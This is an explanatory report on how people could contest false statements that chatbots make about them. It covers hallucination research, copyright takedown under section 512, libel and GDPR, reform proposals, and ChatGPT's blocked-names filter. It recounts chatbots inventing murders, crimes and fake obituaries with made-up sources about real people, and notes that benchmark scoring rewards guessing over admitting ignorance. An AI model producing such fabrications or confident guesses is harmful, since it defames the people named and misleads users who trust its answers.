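# How people can contest what AI systems say about them: proposals and the evidence from copyright takedown

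## How AI systems make statements about people, and how takedown works

Chatbots and AI search summaries sometimes give false answers to questions about real people. A Norwegian man, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, asked ChatGPT about himself and read that he had murdered two of his children and been sentenced to 21 years in prison. The invented story correctly included his home town and the number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by noyb, the European privacy group that filed a complaint about it.

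An "AI statement" is anything a chatbot or AI search summary produces about an identifiable person, true or false. A contest mechanism is a procedure that person can use to get the provider, meaning the company that runs the system, to review, correct or suppress the statement. Several proposals would create such mechanisms, and copyright takedown is a precedent with a long record. Since 1998, American law has let copyright owners get material removed from websites and search results by sending a notice. How far that record applies to AI statements depends on how models produce them and how the copyright procedure works.

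### Where false statements come from

A language model is a program that assigns probabilities to sequences of text. Developers first train it on a very large body of writing (pretraining) and then adjust it to answer questions usefully (post-training). To produce an answer, the system computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, appends it and repeats. This process does not look up a record of the person being described. The likely continuations will mostly be true if the training text contained many accurate sentences about that person, but the system can produce sentences that sound equally confident when the training text contained few or none.

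The usual word for false content that a model presents as fact is hallucination. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, show mathematically why pretraining leads to it even when the training text contains no errors. They compare writing a statement with an easier task, sorting ready-made statements into valid and erroneous ones. Any model can do the sorting: count a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold. Now take a test set, half of it valid statements drawn from the training distribution and half of it random errors, and call the share that the model sorts wrongly err_iiv. The share of errors in the model's own output, err, then satisfies

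err ≥ 2 · err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of valid and erroneous plausible statements, and δ measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the training text overall. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so |V|/|E| is small, and the authors argue that δ is also small after pretraining. The first term therefore matters most. A model that cannot distinguish the right birthday from a wrong one will often give a wrong one when it answers.

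Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can learn them only from text that contains them. Kalai and colleagues recover an earlier result that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, one should expect a pretrained model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Most facts about private individuals are presumably also rare in the training data and impossible to infer from anything else.

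The result does not make hallucination inevitable, since a model that always answered "I don't know" would make no errors. Post-training could push models to give that answer more often, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often fails to, because most benchmarks award a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", so guessing raises the score.

Research on the internal workings of models is consistent with this. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found features inside Google's small model Gemma 2 2B that respond to well-known names, and others that respond to names the model cannot recognise. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* describes related work on Anthropic's model Claude, which by default declined to answer questions about unfamiliar people, including an invented "Michael Batkin". When the researchers switched on the signal for a familiar name, Claude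 began to make things up about him. The signal sometimes switches on by mistake and overrides the default in the same way. A half-familiar name may therefore be riskier than one that never occurs in the training text, though this is an inference from the mechanism and neither source measured it.

AI systems also make false statements by repeating false sources. *Reputation Management in the ChatGPT Era* (Binns and Edwards, 2024) begins with a quotation on a clickbait website in which Reuben Binns, "professor of Artificial Intelligence at the University of Cambridge", gives his views on an AI-generated Hagrid. Binns works at Oxford and could not recall hearing of the site. He and Lilian Edwards assume that a language model wrote the quotation. A chatbot that draws on this page will repeat the error, and correcting the chatbot will leave the page online.

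Other statements merge two people who share a name, so each detail may be true of one of them. Binns and Edwards cite a case from the American libel literature in which an AI answer attributed the acts of Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist, to an aerospace expert of the same name.

A model can also garble a true source. ChatGPT named Brian Hood, an Australian mayor, as one of the guilty in a foreign bribery scandal in which he had been the whistleblower. heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* mentions a longtime court journalist whom a chatbot described as the perpetrator in cases he had covered. The name and the crime do occur together in the text, but the model gets the relation between them wrong.

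The last kind of error is a story with no apparent source. Binns and Edwards give two American examples, an invented embezzlement by the radio host Mark Walters and an invented accusation of sexual harassment against the law professor Jonathan Turley. The Holmen story seems to be another, since Silicon UK's *Norwegian Man Files Complaint After ChatGPT Claims He Murdered Children* reports that he has no public profile. But The Decoder's *ChatGPT's bizarre child murder claims about Arve Hjalmar Holmen* points out that nobody has established where the true details in the story came from. An outsider often cannot tell which kind of error has occurred, so a requester (the person or firm that asks for removal or correction) may be unable to say exactly what needs fixing.

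### Why an AI statement is hard to pin down

An AI system can give different answers to the same question. Most systems pick each token at random in proportion to its probability, and one different token early on can change the rest of the answer. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the real date is in autumn. Developers can reduce the randomness by setting a parameter called temperature to zero, so that the system always picks the most probable token. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* observes that commercial models do not reliably return identical text even at this setting.

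A small change in the wording of a question can also change a chatbot's answer a great deal. Binns and Edwards note that with an ordinary database, an engineer can test every possible query and see which ones return a given person's data. This isn't possible with a chatbot, because it accepts any text as input. A requester's screenshot shows only one of a very large number of possible answers, and the provider may try the same prompt and see nothing wrong.

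The source of an answer also matters. Some answers come only from the model's parameters, the numbers adjusted in training that store what the model has learned about the world. For others, the system first runs a search and gives the retrieved pages to the model to summarise, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. AI search summaries work this way, and many chatbots now do so when a user asks about a person. An answer from retrieved pages usually has an identifiable source that someone can check, correct or drop from the results, while an answer from parameters alone does not.

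Retrieval helps. ChatGPT stopped repeating the murder story about Holmen once it began to search the web for people's names, though noyb objects that the false data may still be in the model. Binns and Edwards add that the summary can be no more reliable than the pages it draws on, and that the model may still misread those pages or mix in material from its parameters.

### Notice and takedown under section 512

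Copyright takedown deals with a simpler object, a file or link at a particular address. Its legal basis is section 512 of the US Copyright Act, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998. Congress feared that infringements by users would expose internet companies to crippling liability, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Safe Harbor for Online Service Providers Under Section 512(c)*. The section therefore gives these companies a safe harbor, or protection from money damages, if they promptly remove material after a copyright owner complains about it. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* stresses that compliance is voluntary. However, a provider that ignores a notice loses the protection and may have to defend an infringement suit.

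The procedure starts with a written notice to the provider's registered agent. The notice must identify the copyrighted work and the allegedly infringing material, with enough detail for the provider to find the material. It must also include a signature, contact details, a statement of good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use, and a statement that the information is accurate. The requester does not need a court order, a lawyer or a registered copyright. Under the U.S. Code, the penalty of perjury applies only to the requester's claim to have authority to act for the owner, so being wrong about the infringement is not perjury.

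A provider that receives a valid notice must act "expeditiously" to remove the material or disable access to it. The statute sets no number of days, and the Copyright Office expects large companies to move faster than small ones. No judge reviews the claim before the material is removed. A provider that removes lawful material in good faith is generally immune from a suit by the target, the person whose material it removed. When the provider hosts the material for a user, it keeps this immunity only if it promptly tells the user about the removal.

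The target can then reply with a counter-notice. This must identify the removed material and state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that it was removed by mistake or misidentification. It must also give the target's name, address and telephone number, and consent to the jurisdiction of a federal court. The provider sends a copy to the requester, who learns where the target lives. The provider then restores the material 10 to 14 business days after receiving the counter-notice, unless the requester reports having sued. So even if the target replies at once and is plainly in the right, the material stays offline for at least two working weeks. The target could also lose their account, because providers must have a policy of closing the accounts of repeat infringers.

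Search engines must remove links on notice to keep their safe harbor, but the duties to notify and restore cover only material that a provider stores for a subscriber. The owner of a delisted page may therefore never hear of the request. An AI statement has no uploader, so if a legislature copied section 512 unchanged, there would be no one to notify and no one entitled to send a counter-notice, even though readers might lose a true and useful answer.

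The statute provides one remedy against false claims, section 512(f). Anyone who "knowingly materially misrepresents" that material infringes, or that it was removed by mistake, owes damages and legal costs to those injured by the misrepresentation. The word "knowingly" makes this remedy difficult to use. The law professor Eric Goldman writes in *Does 512(f) Apply Differently to Counternotices Compared to Takedown Notices?* that courts have applied the word strictly for more than 20 years. Courts have generally asked what the sender actually believed, though some now also accept willful blindness, which means deliberately avoiding the truth.

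A recent ruling, in *Channel 781 v. WCAC*, shows how little a sender has to do. The man who decided on the notices had read about fair use, the doctrine that permits some unauthorised copying for purposes such as criticism and news reporting, and had watched a short video about it. According to the digital rights group EFF, the court held that this was enough because the law does not require "a perfect or even reasonable fair use analysis". Claims under 512(f) seldom get past the first stage of a lawsuit. *It Takes a Lot for 512(f) Claims to Survive* (Goldman, 2026) describes one that did, in which the defendants had publicly discussed the legal standards that applied to their own conduct, which few others are likely to do.

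### Data protection and libel

In Europe, people who object to an AI statement about them already have some legal recourse under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers any information about an identified or identifiable living person. Article 5(1)(d) requires organisations to keep such data accurate. Article 15 gives people the right to see what data an organisation holds on them, Article 16 lets them have inaccurate data corrected, and Article 17 lets them have data erased on certain grounds. Independent regulators enforce these rights, which in principle spares the individual the cost of a lawsuit. It is disputed whether the rights apply to the model itself. Hamburg's data protection commissioner argued in 2024 that language models store only fragments of words and abstract patterns, and therefore no personal data. Binns and Edwards reply that a pattern can carry information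 about a particular person, much as an encrypted file does for whoever holds the key.

Libel is written defamation. In English law it means publishing a false statement that tends to lower a person's reputation in the eyes of a reasonable reader, and since 2013 the claimant must also show serious harm. The claimant does not have to prove intent, and someone who repeats a libel is in principle as responsible as its author. American law is harder on claimants and also requires fault on the publisher's part, which is awkward to assess when software composed the words. The normal remedy is damages. Binns and Edwards doubt that most victims want damages, since money does not stop the chatbot from giving other people the same answer.

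### Why copyright supplies most of the evidence

Takedown notices are private letters, and for years companies and copyright owners were reluctant to release them, which held back research, according to *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (Urban, Karaganis and Schofield, 2016). Lumen, a public archive at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, made many of these notices available for study. Wendy Seltzer founded it in 2002 as Chilling Effects, a name that refers to the worry that legal threats deter lawful speech. Companies such as Google, Wikipedia and WordPress send it copies of the removal requests they receive. By the end of 2021 it held over 18 million notices covering almost four and a half billion web addresses, according to Lumen's *About Us*. A later article, Harvard Law School's *Shine on*, puts the total at about 35 million, with some 8 million more arriving in a year. Urban and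 colleagues could draw a random sample from more than 108 million requests that reached the archive within six months. People who complain to a chatbot company about an AI statement usually do so privately, so researchers have no similar collection to sample.

The Lumen archive has gaps. Companies contribute voluntarily, and in the six months that Urban and colleagues studied, most of the requests concerned Google's web search. Lumen does not check whether a claim is valid or verify the sender's identity. Google forwards notices whether or not it acts on them, and only some companies report what they did, so a notice shows that someone requested a removal but often not whether the material came down.

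## Proposals for contesting AI statements, and the incentives they create

The proposals for AI statements differ mainly in how much a requester has to prove and what the provider then has to do. Some cover only invented quotations and crimes, while others would let people challenge almost anything an AI system produces about them. Under all of them, a provider that receives a complaint can drop the statement, keep it, or pay someone to check whether the complaint is right, and the legal rule changes how much each option costs.

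### Blocking a false statement after notice

In *Large Libel Models?* (2023), Eugene Volokh argues that American libel law can already hold AI companies responsible for what their programs produce. The main obstacle is the company's state of mind. A public official who sues for libel must show "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. A private person can often win by showing negligence, a lack of reasonable care. A company designing a chatbot cannot know which falsehoods the chatbot will later produce about whom, so at that stage the company will hardly ever have the knowledge that actual malice requires.

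A complaint can put an AI company on notice that its chatbot is making a false statement. Volokh, a law professor who writes on free speech, gives an example in *Knowing/Reckless Falsehood Theories in "Large Libel Models" Lawsuits Against AI Companies*, part of a draft article posted on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy. A chatbot has linked a man, R.R., to a federal crime and supplied press quotations about it. R.R. tells the company that the quotations do not appear in the publications named, which a search of Google and Lexis/Nexis should confirm, and that there is no record of a federal prosecution. Volokh argues that the company then knows the allegation is false, or at least probably false, and is publishing a knowing or reckless falsehood if it fails to block it "fairly promptly". He does not specify a number of days.

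The remedy he has in mind is a filter outside the model. The company would write the code once and have it compare each answer with a table of assertions that the system should not output. Each justified complaint would add an entry to the table. Volokh concedes that the filter would block some harmless mentions of R.R. and miss some rewordings of the allegation, but the law would ask only for reasonable steps. He would also make the company prove that such a filter is impractical, if it thinks so. (How well blocking works is a technical question that researchers have tested.)

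Volokh limits the duty to falsehoods that the company can check. If a chatbot accurately reports an allegation from a credible source and the person disputes the source, he is inclined to think that the company should not have to investigate. This limit protects a good deal of true and important reporting, but it leaves some victims without help. The fake quotation attributed to Reuben Binns appears on a website, so a provider could answer that it had repeated a source, and the dispute would then be about whether a clickbait site is credible. The duty fits Holmen's case much better because there is no source for the murders.

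John Goldberg, a tort scholar at Harvard, found most of the article "Large Libel Models" persuasive. His one reservation, which Volokh quotes in *Prof. John Goldberg (Harvard) on "Large Libel Models"*, is that the prospects for liability are "in some ways less grim" than the article suggests.

A later plan would add a similar test to section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, the 1996 law that protects internet companies from most liability for what their users post. Under the James Madison Institute's *AI, Free Speech, and Fitting LLMs Into Existing Law* (2025), a provider would lose that protection only if all the test's conditions were met. The claimant must give enough context for the provider to verify the fabrication and must show concrete harm to reputation or income. The provider must also have failed to remove, correct or mitigate the statement within a reasonable time, adjusted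 for scale and technical feasibility.

Both plans leave the procedure to the companies. American trademark law has worked this way for years. Courts expect a platform to act once it knows of a specific infringement, but they prescribe almost nothing else. Michael Goodyear examined the public trademark policies of 45 large platforms and counted 39 different pieces of information that they asked complainants for. Fewer than half of the platforms publicly offered the accused user a counter-notice, although copyright law had given them a model. If the law required AI companies only to act on notice, their procedures would probably vary just as much, and appeals would probably be the part they most often left out.

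### Judging the system's design

*Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) reports that ChatGPT 3.5 produced a false claim that co-author Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, had been liable for misappropriating trade secrets. Lemley has written academic articles about trade secrets, which may explain the association.

Like Volokh, Henderson and colleagues think that a company may be liable if it knows that its software keeps producing a particular falsehood and does nothing. But they object to making knowledge the test, because a company that has people review and correct its model's answers collects evidence that it knew of the danger, and would be safer if it never looked. They would drop the state-of-mind requirement for AI-generated speech and ask whether the company designed its system using standard practices for reducing false statements.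 A company that did so would have a safe harbor.

Notice and takedown could be one of the practices, once someone has told the developer of a "persistent error". Henderson and colleagues admit that it fits chatbots badly, since a chatbot writes a new answer each time and there is often nothing to take down. They also cite the abuse of copyright notices and want safeguards against people who make unsupported claims of defamation to get true statements removed. They do not specify what those safeguards would be.

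Henderson and colleagues' analysis also shows why a requester needs to supply the user's question, not just a screenshot of the answer. Suppose a chatbot produces an account of a robbery by Brian Lee. This is a false factual claim if the user asked what crimes Lee had committed, but it is fiction, and not defamatory, if the user asked for a story about a robber of that name. Henderson and colleagues find it ambiguous when a user asks for facts to support the argument that Lee committed a robbery on a certain night.

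### A hearing or a reply

Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue from due process, the principle that people should be able to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. American proposals at the time mostly aimed to regulate AI systems as a whole, through audits and impact assessments. Kaminski and Urban argue for an individual right as well, and they study four existing procedures as models: the GDPR's right to contest automated decisions, copyright takedown, American rules for disputing credit card charges, and the European right to be forgotten. Urban also co-wrote the study of takedown practice that drew on the Lumen archive.

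Kaminski and Urban wrote about decisions, such as university admissions and loans, but an AI statement is not itself a decision. If a landlord asks a chatbot about an applicant and then turns the applicant down, the landlord has made the decision, and the applicant may never learn why. Their concerns about procedure still apply to AI statements: whether people learn that there is something to contest, who hears them, and what reasons they get. Kaminski and Urban give guidance for designing a right to contest and do not tie it to a single remedy or deadline.

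A provider could also leave the answer in place and show the person's correction or reply beside it. Credit reporting offers a precedent. Under the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, a consumer who disputes an entry can normally have the credit bureau reinvestigate it within 30 days, and can add a short statement to the file if that does not settle the dispute. Article 16 of the GDPR likewise lets people add a supplementary statement when data about them is incomplete.

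A reply does less damage than a removal if the requester is lying, because readers still see the original claim. The provider also does not have to decide who is right. But a reply to an accusation of murder repeats the accusation to every reader, and since the wording of answers varies, the provider would need a way to recognise when the reply is relevant. An American law that compelled replies might also be unconstitutional. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates, and Volokh argues that the output of AI programs deserves as much constitutional protection as a newspaper's.

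### Takedown rules for digital replicas and intimate images

Two American measures apply notice and takedown to fake images or voices of people. Neither covers an ordinary written answer about someone, but they show how legislators use the copyright model when a complaint concerns a person.

The NO FAKES bill would give people a right over digital replicas, meaning realistic AI imitations of their voice or likeness. A platform could avoid liability by removing every instance of a replica after being notified that the person imitated had not authorised it. A platform that ignored the notice would face a penalty of $5,000 for each copy made, transmitted or displayed. The bill would cap the penalties at $1 million if the platform proved in court that it had an objectively reasonable belief that the material was lawful.

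EFF objects that the NO FAKES bill has weaker safeguards than copyright law. Under section 512, a requester who receives a counter-notice must sue to keep the material offline. NO FAKES would instead give the target of the notice 14 days to go to court, and few activists or citizen journalists have a lawyer ready. The bill would punish false notices only if they were "knowing", a requirement that has made section 512(f) hard to use. EFF wants an objective standard, under which an unreasonable belief would not excuse a false notice.

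Supporters reply that a platform cannot know by itself whether a singer agreed to a synthetic copy of her voice, so she needs a way to notify it. YouTube made this argument when it endorsed the bill in 2025. The bill also exempts uses such as news reporting, criticism and parody. The argument about consent is sound, since the person depicted knows whether she gave it, but she is a much less reliable judge of whether a parody of her is lawful.

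The TAKE IT DOWN Act is already in force. It covers intimate images shared without consent, whether real or "digital forgeries" made with AI. A valid removal request needs a signature, enough information to find the image, a brief statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent, and contact details, according to Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and any known identical copies. Each violation can bring a civil penalty of $53,088, according to *Take It Down Act enforcement starts now* (2026) by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency.

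President Trump signed the Act on May 19, 2025, and platforms had a year to prepare. Indicator's *Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes* describes a check of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the deadline. The check found some way to report fake intimate images on all of them except Apple's App Store. Google Search had a specific option for content that falsely shows someone in a sexual act. Bluesky put its option under "Adult content" and seemed to require an account, which many victims will not have.

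The day after the deadline, the FTC sent warning letters to 12 websites that turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes (JURIST, *US Federal Trade Commission warns 12 'nudify' websites*, 2026). The FTC stated in the letters that they were not a formal finding of a violation. In September it published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), which directs people to its complaint site if a platform has not acted after 48 hours. The Act also makes it a crime to publish such images. *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars* (Cole, 2026) reports that James Strahler was sentenced to 15 years for crimes involving real and AI-generated sexual images and threats of violence.

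None of this shows how many requests were false or how many lawful images were removed. In Techdirt's *Hey Platforms*, Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, explains that these figures are missing because the Act does not require platforms to publish statistics. The Act also gives the target of a request no right of appeal, sets no penalty for requests made in bad faith, and protects platforms that remove lawful material. She expects platforms to remove material without checking the requests, and she fears that political speech and consensual material posted by sex workers will be taken down. President Trump told Congress that he would use the law for himself too. Pfefferkorn also thinks the procedure could help victims a great deal, and that only the platforms will know which of these effects it is having.

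The case for fast removal is stronger for intimate images than for AI statements. An intimate image harms the person shown as soon as others see it, and its being authentic is no defence, so there is less to investigate. Whether to remove a statement that someone committed fraud depends on whether it is true, and 48 hours may be too short to find out.

### What providers offer now

OpenAI and Anthropic already accept complaints about AI statements, mainly because of privacy law. *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* directs people to a request on OpenAI's privacy portal called "Remove my personal data from ChatGPT responses". According to the page, some privacy laws, including the GDPR, may entitle people to this when information is inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or no longer appropriate. These grounds are much broader than Volokh's duty, because they can cover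 true statements that are irrelevant or out of date. One version of OpenAI's privacy policy, archived by ConductAtlas, also invites people to request correction or removal when ChatGPT gives inaccurate information about them.

When OpenAI introduced a form for requesting the removal of personal data, it said that a request did not guarantee removal and that it would balance privacy against public interests such as access to information, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI introduces personal data removal form*.

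Anthropic likewise recognises that laws such as the GDPR let people object to the use of their data in training, or ask the company to erase or correct the data. But in its privacy policy, it promises only "a reasonable effort" to correct inaccurate personal data in outputs, and warns that the complexity of its models may sometimes make this impossible.

In 2024, OpenAI received 76,626 correction requests from users worldwide and denied 1,066 of them (about 1.4%), according to its *California privacy rights reporting*. It also denied 12,728 of 751,976 deletion requests (about 1.7%). These totals cover all kinds of personal data, including requests that nobody disputes, such as correcting an account detail or deleting an old account, so they don't measure how OpenAI treats disputed answers about people. Denial rates this low would be alarming if the requests concerned AI statements, because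 they would suggest that OpenAI grants nearly every request.

| Proposal or procedure | Trigger | What the requester must show | Remedy | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volokh | Notice of a specific false statement | Facts the company can check | Filter that blocks the statement | "Fairly promptly" |
| James Madison Institute | Notice of a fabrication | Context to verify it, and actual harm | Removal, correction or mitigation | Reasonable time |
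| Henderson and colleagues | Careless design; for takedown, a persistent error | That the company departed from standard practice | Liability, with a safe harbor for good practice | None fixed |
| Kaminski and Urban | A significant AI decision | Depends on the design of the right | A fair procedure | None fixed |
| Reply beside the answer | A disputed statement | Depends on the design | Answer stays, with the reply | None fixed |
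| NO FAKES bill | Notice of an unauthorised replica | Lack of consent | Removal of all instances | Target has 14 days to sue |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act | Request about an intimate image | Good-faith belief that consent was lacking | Removal, including identical copies | 48 hours |
| OpenAI's request | Personal data in ChatGPT's answers | Inaccurate, excessive, irrelevant or outdated data | Removal or correction, at OpenAI's judgment | None stated in the policy |
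| Anthropic's request | Inaccurate personal data in outputs | The inaccuracy | "Reasonable effort" to correct | None stated in the clause |

### Why removal is cheaper than checking

The worry that services will remove too much if they become liable once notified of a post is older than copyright takedown. Goodyear recounts *Zeran v. America Online*, which a federal appeals court heard in 1997. Someone had posted fake advertisements for tasteless T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing that listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number, and he received death threats. He complained that AOL had taken too long to remove the posts. The court held that section 230 protected AOL even if it had notice, partly because liability upon notice "reinforces service providers' incentives to restrict speech".

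A short calculation shows how strong this incentive can be. A provider receives a complaint and does not know whether it is valid. Let p be the chance that it is, L the provider's loss if it ignores a valid complaint, and V its loss if it drops a true statement. Ignoring the complaint costs pL on average, and granting it unread costs (1 − p)V. Granting is therefore cheaper when

pL > (1 − p)V, or equivalently p > V / (L + V)

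If L = $10,000 and V = $1, figures chosen only for illustration, the threshold is 1 in 10,001. A provider that expects one complaint in a thousand to be valid therefore saves money by granting all thousand, which removes 999 true statements.

The provider could instead pay someone to review each complaint. The only cost of a perfect review is its price, c, so it makes sense when c is lower than both pL and (1 − p)V. If V is $1, (1 − p)V can never exceed $1, so a $20 review is never worthwhile, whatever p is. If half of all complaints are valid, V must be above $40 before the provider has a reason to pay for the review.

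Real reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly reject 2% of valid complaints, and each wrongful rejection costs the provider $10,000. If half of all complaints are valid, these mistakes add an average of $100 to the cost of each review, and V now has to exceed $240. A language model could perhaps check a complaint for ten cents, but if it made the same mistakes, the provider would still lose an average of $100 per complaint.

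Ignoring a false complaint often costs the provider money, because the person may sue anyway. The calculation so far leaves this cost out. Volokh points out in *"Large Libel Models" Lawsuits, the Aggregate Costs of Liability* (The Volokh Conspiracy) that a company must defend each claim at great expense even if it wins. If the expected cost of defending a false claim is greater than V, the provider saves money by giving in, even when it is certain the complaint is false.

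Platforms face little legal risk for removing lawful material. Volokh observes in First Amendment Watch's *Eugene Volokh on Section 230, Generative AI and the First Amendment* that, by and large, platforms would not be liable for taking material down even without section 230. The TAKE IT DOWN Act sets a penalty of up to $53,088 for leaving an image up and grants immunity for removing a lawful one. Even if the FTC pursued only one violation in a hundred, the expected penalty would be about $531. With V at $1, a platform would then do best to grant every request if more than about 1 in 530 were valid.

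### What would change the result

Lowering damages would not be enough to make providers review complaints. If L were $10, the threshold would rise to 1 in 11, so providers would ignore more complaints, but they would still have no reason to pay $20 for a review.

Immunity during the review would address a different part of the problem by letting a provider take its time checking a complaint without facing liability. If the immunity also covered honest mistakes, the $100 in the example would disappear, and a careful review would be safe. But the review would still cost $20 and removal $1, so the provider would still have a financial reason to remove the statement without checking. The safe harbor that Henderson and colleagues propose has this weakness if companies qualify by having a complaints procedure, regardless of how they decide complaints.

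Penalties for false requests should reduce the number of false complaints, so fewer true statements would be removed. But the remaining complaints would be more likely to be valid, which would give the provider even less reason to read them.

A penalty for wrongful removal would directly raise V. If a provider owed $500 for removing a true statement and one such case in ten came to light, V would rise by $50. If half of all complaints were valid and the law excused honest mistakes, a $20 review would then cost less than removal. American lawmakers could have trouble imposing such a penalty, because punishing a company for declining to publish something raises much the same constitutional problem as a compelled reply.

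Stricter requirements for evidence would make reviews faster. If R.R. has to name the missing quotation and the publication, a clerk can search for it in minutes, whereas a claim that an answer is "false and defamatory" could take days to investigate. This is a practical strength of Volokh's proposal, but it favours people who can produce evidence. Someone whom a chatbot falsely accuses of an unrecorded act, such as harassing a colleague, may have no evidence to send.

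### Nobody to send a counter-notice

Copyright law relies on uploaders as well as platforms to protect lawful material. The person who uploaded a video usually cares about it far more than the platform does and knows whether they had permission to use a song. They can send a counter-notice, which gives the platform new information and lets it restore the video without taking on liability, as long as it follows the procedure.

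With an AI statement, nobody fills this role. The user who asked the question may have closed the window, and does not know whether the answer was true. Other people, such as the victims of a fraud or the fraudster's next customers, may have a strong interest in a true statement, but they do not know about the complaint. Only the provider can defend the statement, and as the calculation shows, it may have only a dollar at stake.

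If a politician persuades an AI provider to suppress a true answer about his conviction, no particular person loses a video or an account. This weakens the other safeguards too. A charge for wrongful removal works only if someone discovers the removal, and a penalty for a false request works only if someone has suffered a loss and can sue. Under section 512(f), that person is normally the one whose material was taken down.

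When an AI answer is based on retrieved web pages, the publishers of those pages could partly fill the role of an uploader who files a counter-notice. If a summary relies on a newspaper report, the provider could notify the newspaper, which has a reputation to defend and might have the reporter's notes. Credit reporting works somewhat like this, since a bureau must pass disputes to the lender that supplied the entry. The newspaper would have less at stake than an uploader whose video was removed, because its article stays online. If an answer comes only from a model's parameters, there may be no publisher to notify. A legislature could also appoint an independent body to check a sample of granted requests for statements that were true, which would supply some of the scrutiny that counter-notices were meant to provide.

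A provider can also avoid complaints by producing less about people. Volokh expects companies that fear negligence suits to limit output that mentions real names. Henderson and colleagues worry that systems that produce only praise, or nothing, could conceal the truth about a sexual predator. Unlike a copyright takedown, a decision to train a model to avoid a subject leaves no notice that someone could later study.

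### How far reputation protects true statements

The assumption that V is only $1 may be too pessimistic. A chatbot that refused to discuss any politician who complained would lose users to its competitors. A video platform loses little when it removes one clip among billions, but reliable answers are a large part of what a chatbot company sells. False statements also hurt the provider's reputation, which gives it a commercial reason to find out which complaints are right.

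This argument works best for well-known people. Suppose each missing answer costs a provider one cent in lost goodwill. If users ask about a senator's bribery conviction 100,000 times a year, dropping it costs the provider $1,000 a year, so even the error-prone review described above is worth its $120. If 20 people a year ask about a local builder's fraud conviction, perhaps because they are about to hire him, dropping it costs the provider 20 cents a year, far less than the review.

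Users must also notice that something is missing. They will complain if a chatbot refuses to discuss a senator at all, and the press may cover it, but they may not notice if it describes the senator's career fluently and leaves out a conviction. Competition therefore pushes providers to replace crude name filters with the precise blocking that Volokh recommends. Precise blocking removes less true information, but it makes a wrongful removal harder for anyone outside the company to detect.

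## Technical tests of blocking, correcting and deleting what a model says

A provider that grants a request still has to stop its system from repeating the statement. It can block a name after the model has written it, give the model an instruction, screen the answers with a second program, supply a corrected source, change the model's parameters, or train a new model. Each measure goes deeper into the system than the one before, and the deeper ones are mostly harder to control.

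A good correction would stop the false statement even when users reword the question or ask in another language. It would not affect true statements about the person or others with the same name, and it would still work after the provider updates the system.

An invented case makes the measures easier to compare. Peter Brown, a school caretaker in York, has no criminal record, but a chatbot says he was convicted of fraud in 2016. Another Peter Brown, a builder in Cardiff, does have such a conviction. The caretaker wants the false statement removed, but people about to hire the builder would want to see the true one.

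### ChatGPT's name filter

A name filter is a program that runs between the model and the user. It searches each answer for the names on a list and stops the answer when it finds one, without changing the model.

The best-known filter of this kind is ChatGPT's, and its history starts with complaints in early 2023. In The Register article *ChatGPT should be considered a malevolent AI and destroyed* (2023), the privacy technologist Alexander Hanff described asking ChatGPT who he was. It summarised his career fairly well but added that he had died in 2019. When he asked for evidence, ChatGPT named newspapers that had supposedly reported his death and gave links to obituaries that had never existed. Other people asked the same question and got similar answers. Hanff wrote to OpenAI and had received no reply when his article appeared.

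He also reported that ChatGPT had stopped describing him as dead after several people told it in their chats that he was alive, and he believed their corrections had caused the change. But a correction typed into one chat does not by itself change the model for other users. Answers also vary from run to run, so a few correct ones could not show that the error was gone.

Brian Hood, the Australian mayor and whistleblower whom ChatGPT had falsely described as a criminal, had more success because he threatened to sue. OpenAI agreed in April 2023, within the 28 days he had given it, to filter out the false statements, according to Ars Technica's *Certain names make ChatGPT grind to a halt, and we know why* (2024). Hood's name may have been the first entry in the filter. About a month after his threat, a reader of the technology blog Techdirt noticed that ChatGPT stopped responding when it reached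 his name, according to the blog's *The Curious Case Of ChatGPT’s Banned Names*, but few other people paid attention for the next year and a half.

In late November 2024, Reddit users found that ChatGPT could not write "David Mayer". However they phrased the request, it displayed "I'm unable to produce a response" and ended the chat. *ChatGPT refuses to say one specific name* (Cuthbertson, 2024) describes a user who changed their account name to David Mayer and could not get ChatGPT to repeat it. People soon found five more names with the same effect: Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

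Some of these people had an obvious history with ChatGPT. Turley had written about the sexual harassment accusation that it invented, and Scorza, a board member of Italy's data protection authority, had written about using the right to be forgotten against it. But Zittrain, a Harvard law professor who studies internet governance, had made no complaint and did not know why his name was blocked. Nobody could explain why Faber's was, either. Mark Walters, who had sued OpenAI, was not on the list. One theory was that the two professors were blocked because the New York Times cited their work in its copyright suit against OpenAI, but 404 Media's *Not Just 'David Mayer'* found that the names of other writers cited there worked normally.

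Ars Technica concluded that OpenAI had built the filter to stop false statements about people who had complained. Techdirt objected that this was the same speculation everyone else was offering. Benj Edwards, who wrote the Ars Technica article, replied in the comments that OpenAI knew of his reporting and had not disputed it. His explanation fits Hood's case well, but it does not settle whether the same reason applies to Zittrain's.

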